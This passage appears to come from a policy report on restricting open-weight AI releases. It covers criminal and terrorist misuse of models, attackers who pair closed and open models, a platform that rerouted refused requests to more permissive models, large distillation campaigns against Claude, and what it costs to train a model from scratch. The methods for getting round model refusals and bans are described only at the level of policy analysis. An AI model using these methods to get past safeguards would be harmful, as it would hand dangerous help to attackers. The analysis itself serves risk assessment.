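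This result is limited evidence about commercial services because 23 of the 27 models were open-weight. Outsiders had removed the refusals from two of those 23, which then complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. These two models don't account for the overall result, though. Even if all their answers gave meaningful help, more than a quarter of the answers from the other 25 models would also have done so, assuming every model answered about the same number of questions.

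The models also complied more often when the user claimed to be a researcher (42 percent) than when the user announced a harmful purpose (17 percent). Some of those answers would have been appropriate for a real researcher, so the test may overstate how often the models complied when they should have refused. But it probably understates what a persistent user could get, since most people ask again after a refusal.

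Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were among the safest models in the pilot. Someone who uses Falcon3 unaltered may therefore get less help than a customer of a poorly protected commercial service.

### What the public record misses

Nearly all the detailed cases come from companies that reviewed their own customers' requests. Requests to a model running on a private computer don't reach any company, so they can't be studied this way. Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, so it had to assume that attackers use other leading models in similar ways.

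The effect on the public record could be very large. Suppose that 500 criminals use commercial services and another 500 run open-weight models privately. If providers catch 30 percent of the first group and investigators learn about 2 percent of the second, the record will contain 150 cases of commercial misuse and 10 of private use. Commercial services would then account for 94 percent of known cases although the two groups were the same size. (All of these inputs are invented.)

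In one of Anthropic's cases, a consultant who apparently worked with Mali's intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant, which stopped the development work with Claude but didn't affect the system already in use, because it ran on local models. If the consultant had also used a local model to write the software, Anthropic would never have known about it. This was a state project, but a criminal group could work in the same way.

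Investigators can also start from the attack, but its traces may not show whether an AI model helped, or which one. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first attacker the company had identified with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that. Seized computers would provide better evidence of private use, but police and courts usually take months or years to make such evidence public.

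Anthropic also cannot tell whether someone it bans from Claude gives up or switches to another model, such as GLM-5.3. A long list of disrupted operations is therefore evidence that a provider can cut off access to its own model, but little evidence that doing so stopped the crimes.

The record clearly shows that criminals can do serious damage with closed commercial models. This supports the view that rogue actors would manage without open releases, at least in hacking. But the record can't show that criminals prefer closed models, or that open-weight models play a small part in crime.

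### Combining open and closed models

Attackers can use several models together, as well as switching to another route when one is blocked. They can give a strong closed model the steps that look harmless and an unguarded model the steps that the closed one would refuse. People debating restrictions often treat the routes only as substitutes for one another.

Suppose an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed. A closed model succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time but refuses two of them. An open-weight model refuses nothing but succeeds at each step only 80 percent of the time. If the steps are independent and the attacker can't do any of them without help, the chances of success are:

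- closed model alone: 0, because of the two refusals
- open model alone: 0.8^10 ≈ 11 percent
- both together: 0.95^8 × 0.8^2 ≈ 42 percent

These figures are invented, but they show how testing each model alone can greatly understate the risk an open-weight model adds and overstate the protection a closed model's safeguards provide. Neither developer would see the combined figure in its own tests.

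Attackers combine models, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that they may use different ones at different points in an operation. The French-speaking hacktivist had AI agents check findings from several models. A Chinese military researcher, who was not a rogue actor, ran a private model alongside Claude while building software for attacking air defences.

The clearest example of rerouting is a platform that gave life scientists covert access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. When Claude would refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days and later changed the software to send biology questions to more permissive models. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm, but a criminal could copy the arrangement, and the case shows that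 a ban may achieve little against someone with a steady supply of new accounts.

A closed model with poor safeguards could also serve as the second model in such a pair, and older open-weight models would remain available. Both limit what a general restriction could achieve. In the example, replacing the open model with an older one that succeeds 60 percent of the time would lower the combined chance from 42 to 24 percent. A general restriction would reduce the risk from such combinations most if developers of closed models also improved their weakest safeguards.

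### Whether terrorists would use these tools

Some terrorism researchers doubt that AI matters much for terrorists, who have usually preferred tools that are cheap, reliable, familiar and easy to adapt. In the 1970s, for instance, the Provisional IRA built bombs with a simple Swiss timer made to remind motorists about their parking meters. These researchers accept that AI speeds up propaganda, translation and research on targets, but they see little evidence that it has given terrorists new abilities. Terrorist groups also have reasons to be wary of AI, since models can give false answers and commercial services may record what users ask.

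Tech Against Terrorism's own records show that some attackers have adopted AI anyway. By July 2026, it had counted more than 30 real plots or attacks in which an AI system served as an operational assistant. These involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The count doesn't show that any of the attacks would have failed without AI. The count is also fairly easy to reconcile with the sceptics' view, because a chatbot on a phone has become a cheap and familiar tool.

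If the sceptics are right, open-weight releases add little terrorist risk for now, since most terrorists will use whatever ordinary chatbot is available and gain only some convenience from it. But if terrorists prefer easy tools, that also weakens the claim that rogue actors would get powerful models by other means. Someone who won't use a complicated tool is unlikely to steal a model's weights, train a model, or spend seven hours looking for a jailbreak. They would rarely use these routes unless someone else did the work and offered the result in a simple form.

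The largest open-weight models don't meet the sceptics' standard on their own either, because of the hardware they need. But a version with its safeguards removed would suit a terrorist very well if someone ran it as an ordinary website that didn't refuse requests or report its users. If open-weight releases were generally restricted, anyone running such a site would have to use an older model, a stolen one, or a wrapper like Xanthorox that stops working when the provider closes its accounts.

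## Distillation: the campaigns to copy Claude

After a developer bans a customer, the customer still has the model's earlier answers and can use them to train another model, a process called distillation. The US government and Anthropic say that Chinese companies have distilled American models on a huge scale. Several of those companies publish their own models' weights.

### How distillation works

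The people training the new model, known as the student, first choose prompts, such as maths problems or programming tasks. They send the prompts to the stronger model, the teacher, and save its answers, usually throwing out the bad ones. They then train the student on the remaining prompts and answers, and test it on new questions to see whether it has learned a skill or only memorised examples.

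During training, the student predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time. For an answer of n tokens, the training software adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(t)

where p(t) is the probability the student gave to the token that the teacher wrote at position t. A token to which the student gave a probability of 10 percent adds about 2.3 to the sum, while one at 90 percent adds about 0.1. After many small adjustments, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written.

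An older version of the method, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2015, trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that customers can't do this through an API, because it doesn't give them the probabilities they need. They have to train the student on the teacher's text alone.

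Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a small project from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a smaller OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because the answer to one expensive query could be reused many times.

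### From Alpaca to reasoning models

Stanford's Alpaca showed in March 2023 how cheap distillation could be. The team spent less than $500 collecting 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model and less than $100 on computing to train the smallest LLaMA model on them. Alpaca followed instructions much as the OpenAI model did, and for a few weeks it seemed that anyone could copy a leading model for less than $600.

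*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that much of the resemblance was superficial. Imitation improved a student model's style and made it follow instructions more often, but did much less for factual accuracy, programming and problem solving. The people hired to compare answers had trouble seeing the difference, probably because the students sounded as confident as ChatGPT. The study concluded that a company could protect its lead by training a powerful base model, the general model before any such fine-tuning.

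Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, made distillation more useful for problem solving. In early 2025 a team from Stanford, the University of Washington and other institutions trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 problems with worked solutions from a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The model's score on the AIME, a hard American maths competition, rose from about 27 percent to 50 percent, and to 57 percent when the team made it reason for longer.

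A thousand examples can't teach a model much mathematics, so Qwen had probably learned it already and needed to be shown how to work through a long problem, whereas LLaMA in 2023 had less knowledge for the examples to draw out. If so, the newer results largely fit the 2023 study's conclusion about base models.

DeepSeek's experiments with its reasoning model R1 support this. In January 2025 it reported training several Qwen models on about 800,000 examples that it had made with R1. The resulting AIME scores depended heavily on the student's size:

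| Student's parameters | AIME score after distillation |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28.9% |
| 7 billion | 55.5% |
| 14 billion | 69.7% |
| 32 billion | 72.6% |

DeepSeek also tried large-scale reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without R1's examples. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. That model reached only 47 percent, so for a small model, training on R1's examples worked much better than reinforcement learning alone.

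Frontier developers, though, rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and distillation can replace only part of it. A teacher can supply problems and grade the student's attempts, but the student has to make the attempts itself, and Lambert says generating them takes most of the computing power. He also calls the benefits of distillation "jagged". A developer with no training data for a skill can gain a lot from a small amount of the teacher's output, while in other cases the teacher's answers unexpectedly make the student worse.

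### Sixteen million exchanges

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. The companies mostly wanted to copy Claude's reasoning, programming and skill at using software tools over many steps.

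Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies used resellers like those that supply criminals. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests. A single request usually looked harmless, but Anthropic recognised the campaigns from tens of thousands of similar prompts arriving through hundreds of coordinated accounts.

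Anthropic traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of its senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Babu's *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*.

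The campaigns then grew. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5 (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). Alibaba didn't immediately respond either. By September, Anthropic had counted more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July, peaking at nearly three million a day. When Anthropic banned one group of almost 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to another.

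Anthropic says that Moonshot, in its later campaign, also secretly passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Moonshot did this almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

Anthropic competes with all these companies and also campaigns for export controls against China, so it has reasons to make distillation look important. But it can reliably count requests to its own servers. Its evidence about who sent them is somewhat weaker, and it usually can't see what the companies did with the answers.

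Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public couldn't use. Limiting who could query those models seems to have also protected them from copying. The protection was incomplete, because any customer could query Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.

### The September advisory

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA named six companies in a joint advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed the American models each company had targeted. They said DeepSeek had run organised campaigns since late 2024 and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. They also argued that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of the data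 it had taken.

The agencies accused Moonshot of distilling 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Fable could only have contributed to the last part of K3's training, because the public had been able to use it for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot launched K3 on July 16.

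The advisory made a more cautious claim about the Chinese government, saying that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment, and a spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations an attack on China's AI development.

China's Commerce Ministry had already responded in July, when American officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3. Its statement, translated by Georgetown University's CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, says that the accusations lack evidence and apply a double standard, because many American companies have distilled Chinese models. In at least one public example, the American AI company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI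 into Fable-level territory* (2026). Unlike in the alleged campaigns, nobody needed a false account to use K2.5, because Moonshot had published its weights.

The American accusations seem to have some evidence behind them. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and several openly describe training on American models' answers. For example, in an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. These documents show that the practice is common, but they don't show that Moonshot or DeepSeek built its best models that way.

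### How much distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Rogue actors can download Chinese open-weight models, so it matters how much those models depend on distillation. If distillation is the main reason they are so capable, American companies could greatly slow their development by protecting their APIs. If it is a smaller factor, protecting the APIs would delay the models only a little.

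Lambert tried to estimate the effect from Anthropic's February figures. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to make a noticeable difference to its next model. But Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges would total 150 to 400 billion tokens if each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000. That would be enough to improve a model meaningfully, since Lambert's own team had used about 20 billion tokens of comparable data for Olmo 3, an open model. He still doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese companies' success, and noted their strong published work on reinforcement learning.

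Lambert wrote before the Alibaba campaign. On the same assumption about length, its 151 million exchanges would contain between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. Alibaba may not have trained on all of them, since it also used Claude as a research assistant. But its campaign was about nine times as large as Moonshot's and MiniMax's February totals combined, so distillation may have mattered more by the summer than Lambert judged in February.

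Even the accusers say distillation has limits. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote for the company in July that distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch and can bring Chinese models within a few months of the frontier, but does not make them equal or superior to American ones. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argues in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, as calling theft "part of the reason" for rapid Chinese progress.

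Chinese companies have also made their own technical advances. Moonshot said that changes to K3's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient to train as its predecessor, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. But one of those changes was better data, and Moonshot hasn't said where the data came from.

Those who call distillation one factor among several probably have the better case. The best test would be to cut off distillation and see whether the lag grows, but American companies haven't managed to do that.

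### Kimi K3's exploit scores

Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly at building exploits, possibly because distillation left that skill out. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and multi-step tasks. If so, K3's training data would have included little of the advanced hacking that Anthropic blocks.

Nobody outside Moonshot can check this hypothesis directly, because the company has not disclosed K3's training data, but it fits the results. The tests ran the American models with their outer safeguards off, so they measured skills that Moonshot could hardly have seen through a public service. If the hypothesis is right, safeguards on closed models protect people in two ways, by blocking criminals' requests and by keeping dangerous skills out of the copies.

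Anthropic's own research, however, found that a model distilled from a frontier model can help people achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the training exchanges contain little about either subject. This is probably because general reasoning helps with almost everything. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, which makes distillation look more dangerous, and it gave no figure for the size of the effect.

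Both could be partly true. General reasoning may have been enough for the partial credit K3 earned on the V8 flaws, while the final step to code execution required specialised practice. K3 could also have been behind on a difficult skill, as open-weight models usually are.

GLM-5.3's record since then makes a lasting limit unlikely. The US agencies named its developer, Z.AI, as a distiller too, yet by October GLM-5.3 was building working Firefox exploits. Z.AI may have trained it to write exploits without using Claude's outputs, since a computer can automatically check whether an exploit works. To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would train two copies of the same student model, one with hacking examples and one without, and compare their exploits.

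### Distillation by a small group

Rogue actors could probably afford the answers. Fable costs $50 per million output tokens, according to Fortune, so an answer of 10,000 tokens, a plausible length for long reasoning, would cost 50 cents. Lawfare reports that resellers offer Chinese users access to Claude at 70 to 90 percent below official prices, and that their customers include students and hobbyists. The table applies these prices to the number of answers in each project, ignoring the cost of the prompts.

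| Project | Answers | Cost at Fable's price | Cost through a reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths model from early 2025 | 1,000 | $500 | $50–150 |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | 5,000 | $2,500 | $250–750 |
| Alpaca | 52,000 | $26,000 | $2,600–7,800 |
| DeepSeek, February account | 150,000 | $75,000 | $7,500–22,500 |
| MiniMax, February account | 13 million | $6.5 million | $650,000–1.95 million |
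| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | 151 million | $75.5 million | $7.6–22.7 million |

The real costs differed, and Alpaca's answers cost under $500 because they were short and came from a cheaper model. But a group with $50,000, which is more than most terrorist plots in Zhang's figures cost, could buy as many answers from a reseller as DeepSeek allegedly collected, and Conti could have paid for MiniMax's campaign.

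A small campaign would also be harder to notice. Anthropic looks for enormous volumes of repetitive requests, and a few thousand questions spread over a month look like a busy programmer's. A group might not need to ask any questions, because some resellers save their customers' exchanges with Claude and sell them as training data. But buyers risk fraud. The reseller that substituted another model for Claude would have ruined a distillation project without the buyer knowing.

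The teacher's refusals are another obstacle, but *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on a safeguarded model's answers can still increase an open-weight model's harmful capabilities.

Training the student model can be very cheap or quite expensive. The 26-minute run in 2025 used about seven chip-hours, or $21 at the $3 an hour assumed earlier. Adjusting every weight in a model as large as Kimi K3 would need about 45 terabytes of memory, at the roughly 16 bytes per parameter that full training commonly requires. That would take 560 H100 chips, which would cost about $1,700 an hour to rent. Training only a small set of added weights needs far fewer chips. Choosing good examples and noticing when they make the model worse also takes skill that Zhang's microbiology student would not have.

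At present, few rogue actors have a reason to distill Claude themselves. If the American accusations are right, companies with far more money and expertise have already distilled the best closed models and published the resulting models. A criminal who downloads GLM-5.3 would then benefit from that work without prompting Claude.

Without open-weight releases, a small group would have to do the work itself, and it would need a capable student to start from. Alpaca started from LLaMA, and the cheap reasoning models of 2025 started from Qwen. Suppose a base model scores B on some test, the teacher scores T, and distillation closes a fraction f of the gap. The student's score is then

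S = B + f × (T − B)

In an invented example where the teacher scores 90 and f is one half, a base model at 60 would rise to 75, while an older one at 30 would rise only to 60, where the newer one began. The formula also overstates the older model's gain by keeping f the same for both. In DeepSeek's experiments, the smallest student finished far behind the largest after training on the same examples.

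A general restriction would therefore weaken distillation as well as stop downloads of new models. It would not end distillation, because a group could still start from GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, which would make strong students for some time. The group could keep training these old models on better answers from newer closed models, but the students would probably fall further behind their teachers each year.

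A group that needed a better student model would have to obtain a leaked model or pay to train its own base model. If it had a leaked frontier model, it would hardly need distillation, except perhaps to add a particular skill.

Even under a general restriction, Moonshot and Alibaba could distill Claude and sell the resulting models as closed services. Anthropic says its safeguards don't carry over to distilled models, and K3's safeguards did not stop the government testers. A criminal could therefore rent a close imitation of Claude that refused much less. But the company running it would see the requests and could close the account.

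## Building a comparable model without anyone's weights

Leaked weights, borrowed logins and distillation all depend on a model that somebody else built. A group that trained its own model from scratch would need none of them, and no developer could cut off its access. Most groups can't afford to train a frontier model, but the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

### What a frontier model costs

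The chips for the final training run are the easiest part of the cost to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, a very large model from early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Those ranges imply a total between $130 million and nearly $1.2 billion, though all three figures are unlikely to be at the same extreme. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's estimates, in which the most expensive run as of July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as the run for GPT-4 in 2023.

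The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing a model. Before it starts, a company pays for experiments, training data generated by other models, and models it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies, two of which had just disclosed their accounts to sell shares in Hong Kong.

| Company and period | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
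|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $480 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million |

In theory, a company behind the frontier can skip many experiments because the leaders have already found out what works. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's doesn't. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question. Still, the followers evidently spend most of their compute on experiments.

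Some finished models also disappoint. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model. OpenAI could afford a disappointing run, but a group that had saved up for a single run couldn't.

Staff are expensive too. For GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, Epoch AI attributed 29 to 49 percent of the development cost to staff and only 2 to 6 percent to energy, with hardware making up most of the rest. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, and those at DeepSeek between $100,000 and $200,000, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). At the American rate, ten junior researchers would cost about $3.5 million a year, excluding computing costs.

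Training data is harder to price. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it, and companies that publish almost everything else tend to keep it private. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes that Moonshot released K3's weights, code and training infrastructure but withheld the datasets, publishing only how it collected them.

Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion, according to Epoch AI. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, including what it needed to serve customers, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

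### What a leading Chinese model costs

A rogue actor doesn't need the best model in the world, so the cost of a strong open-weight model is a more useful guide. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The Decoder reports that DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token:

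6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 10^25 operations

Under Denain and Wu's assumptions, this amount of computing would cost roughly $12 million to $55 million. They assume that a Chinese-market H800 chip can do about 10^15 operations per second, that training uses 15 to 35 percent of that capacity, and that an hour on the chip costs $1.50 to $3. The estimate covers only the first and longest stage of training, not the later reinforcement learning, data, staff or experiments. If that stage took the same share of research computing as the final runs in the table, the computing for the whole project would cost between $50 million and $570 million.

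The press also reports much lower figures, usually for a single training run. In November 2025, news reports put the cost of training Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking at $4.6 million. In *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*, Lv (2025) quotes the chief executive, Yang Zhilin, as saying that this was not an official number and that the cost was hard to quantify "because a major part is research and experiments".

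### Why the same ability gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that training a program to label photographs in a standard test with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

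Chips improve, so each dollar buys more computing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the gain at 49 percent a year since 2023. Better training methods and data also reduce the computing needed for a given result. Researchers publish many of these improvements, and sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps a great deal. Epoch AI recounts that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

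The size of the gain from methods and data is much disputed:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in the computing needed |
|---|---|
| Three older estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | About 3 to 4 times |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | About 10 times, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, December 2025 | 16 to 60 times |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* includes Dario Amodei's guess of 4 times a year among the older estimates. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation worried about advanced AI, measures how fast the least computing used to reach a given level of ability has fallen. This is the right thing to measure for a group trying to catch up, but the measurement is fragile because each trend line runs through a handful of models and developers often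 don't disclose how much computing they used.

Epoch AI's figure of 10 comes from an informal essay whose author admits the number might change from day to day. The essay calls the evidence poor but considers "several times a year" hard to avoid, because quite different methods all support it. One of its examples is gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that took about as much computing to train as GPT-3 but does far better on a general knowledge exam.

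### How long a group would have to wait

If a capability costs C today and its cost falls by a factor f every year, it costs C / f^t after t years. A group with a fixed budget B can afford it when that amount has fallen to B, which happens after

t = ln(C/B) / ln(f)

If a frontier model's final run costs $300 million and the group has $1 million, C/B is 300, and its natural logarithm is about 5.7. If costs fall threefold each year, the group waits 5.7 / 1.10, or about 5.2 years. If they fall tenfold, it waits about 2.5 years. The next table repeats the calculation using Zhang's figures for what past attackers spent.

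| Budget | Who has spent about this much | Wait if f = 3 | Wait if f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | The dearer terrorist plots in Western Europe | 7.9 years | 3.8 years |
| $1 million | Conti, on a cheap campaign | 5.2 years | 2.5 years |
| $10 million | Conti, on an expensive campaign | 3.1 years | 1.5 years |
| $69 million | Aum Shinrikyo, on sarin | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |

The answer is quite sensitive to f. The group with $1 million would wait 8.2 years if f is 2 and 1.5 years if f is 50, the two ends of Epoch AI's range. The estimates of f cover only methods and data. Adding the 49 percent gain from cheaper chips raises a rate of 3 to 4.5 and shortens the wait from 5.2 years to 3.8.

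The cost of experiments, however, would lengthen the wait. If the group had to pay for them in the same proportion as OpenAI did in 2024, C would be about $3 billion, which adds 2.1 years at f = 3 and one year at f = 10. A group content with something like V4-Pro, at $30 million for the training run, would wait 3.1 years at f = 3 or 1.5 years at f = 10.

These waits are much longer than the four to seven months that open-weight models currently take to match closed ones at hacking. If training its own model were the group's quickest alternative, a general restriction would delay it by between two and five years. But a leak or theft could come first, and a few million dollars would buy a lot of stolen logins in the meantime.

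### The leaders move too

Pilz, Heim and Brown call the falling cost of training a model to a given level of ability the access effect. The same improvements also let anyone with a fixed budget train a better model than before, which they call the performance effect. A company that spends a thousand times as much as a small group benefits from both, so it can stay ahead even as the group reaches the company's earlier level. Large investors therefore tend to discover new dangerous capabilities before smaller actors reach them.

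The leaders also keep raising their budgets. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training frontier models grows about 3.5 times a year. At that rate, a frontier run a year from now would cost about $1.05 billion, and the group with $1 million would wait 6.3 years for that model at f = 3, or 3.0 years at f = 10. So the group falls further behind the frontier every year, even though the cost of training a model of any given capability keeps falling.

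This is more reassuring for some kinds of harm than for others. In hacking, an old capability loses some of its value as defenders with better models fix the flaws it could exploit. Pilz and colleagues think biology may be different, because even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. A given level of capability in biology might therefore stay dangerous no matter how far ahead the leading developers were.

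The leaders' advantage also shrinks on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, and a more accurate one would be of little use. If the ability to hack a poorly defended clinic has a similar ceiling, a gang whose model is five years behind would be at no disadvantage.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that everyone benefits from progress at the same rate, but small groups probably benefit more slowly because leading developers have grown secretive about their methods. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and training in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think such advances now spread mainly when employees change jobs. This rarely helps ransomware gangs, because few of those employees join them.

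Outsiders now learn a good deal from companies that publish weights, because these companies usually publish a technical report too, and often code. A general restriction on weights wouldn't forbid these reports. But a company that could no longer release its weights would have less reason to explain how it built the model, and f might fall for everyone outside the large laboratories.

Some improvements also work best at large scale. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms cut the computing needed for training by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for a factor of less than 100 at small scales, or at most 1.5 a year. One reason is that the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has a bigger advantage at larger scales. In their tests, it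 was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient at thirty times that scale.

Those experiments were tiny, though. At $2 per chip-hour and 25 percent utilization, a group with $1 million could buy about 4 × 10^23 operations, at least 100,000 times as many as any of the experiments used. The rate of 1.5 therefore probably understates what such a group could do.

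Better data may explain more of the progress than better algorithms. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think came close to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to carefully cleaned data. Much of the best data now comes from stronger models, so part of the measured fall in cost is due to distillation, which requires access to one of those models.

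Getting enough chips would be fairly easy for the $1 million run, which would need about 230 H100s for three months. The world had computing power equivalent to around 20 million H100s at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the leading laboratories used less than half of it. A group could rent 230 chips from a smaller cloud company without standing out among ordinary start-ups. Renting the tens of thousands that OpenAI used for GPT-4.5 would be harder, because only a few suppliers can provide that many and the order would prompt questions about the customer.

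The formula can also overestimate the wait. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth as much computing as OpenAI's o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. With C/B at 10, the formula predicts a wait of one year at f = 10 and more than two at f = 3. DeepSeek matched o1-preview in only 4.3 months, presumably because one new idea, reasoning at length before answering, had produced most of the gain and the company already had the staff and chips to copy it. Another such idea could bring a capability within a small group's reach years earlier than the table shows, if the group had people who could use it.

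### Money without skill

Zhang's figures cover what groups spent on particular campaigns, but some groups had far more money available. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimates that victims paid Conti at least $180 million in 2021. That would have covered the main training run for a model like V4-Pro several times over. But Conti had little reason to train a model. It already made that money with stolen passwords and ordinary malware, and a gang today can rent a capable model for a few dollars a task. A criminal business would train its own only if it had no cheaper way to get the same help.

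A group that wants mass casualties might accept a worse trade-off, and Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known example. It had trained scientists and plenty of money, and it worked for years with little police interference, but it failed at most of what it tried. It built a factory to make sarin by the tonne, but the plant never worked as planned. Its attempts to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax caused no known deaths, and the anthrax it sprayed in Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain. The sarin that killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 came from a small, impure batch that the cult had made in a hurry.

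Aum bought buildings and equipment but didn't have people who had done this kind of work before, and a secret programme can't advertise for them or ask outside experts what went wrong. Training a large model also takes practical experience. Someone has to keep hundreds of chips working together for months and notice early when the model has stopped learning. Pilz and colleagues also warn that access to a lot of computing doesn't guarantee a powerful model.

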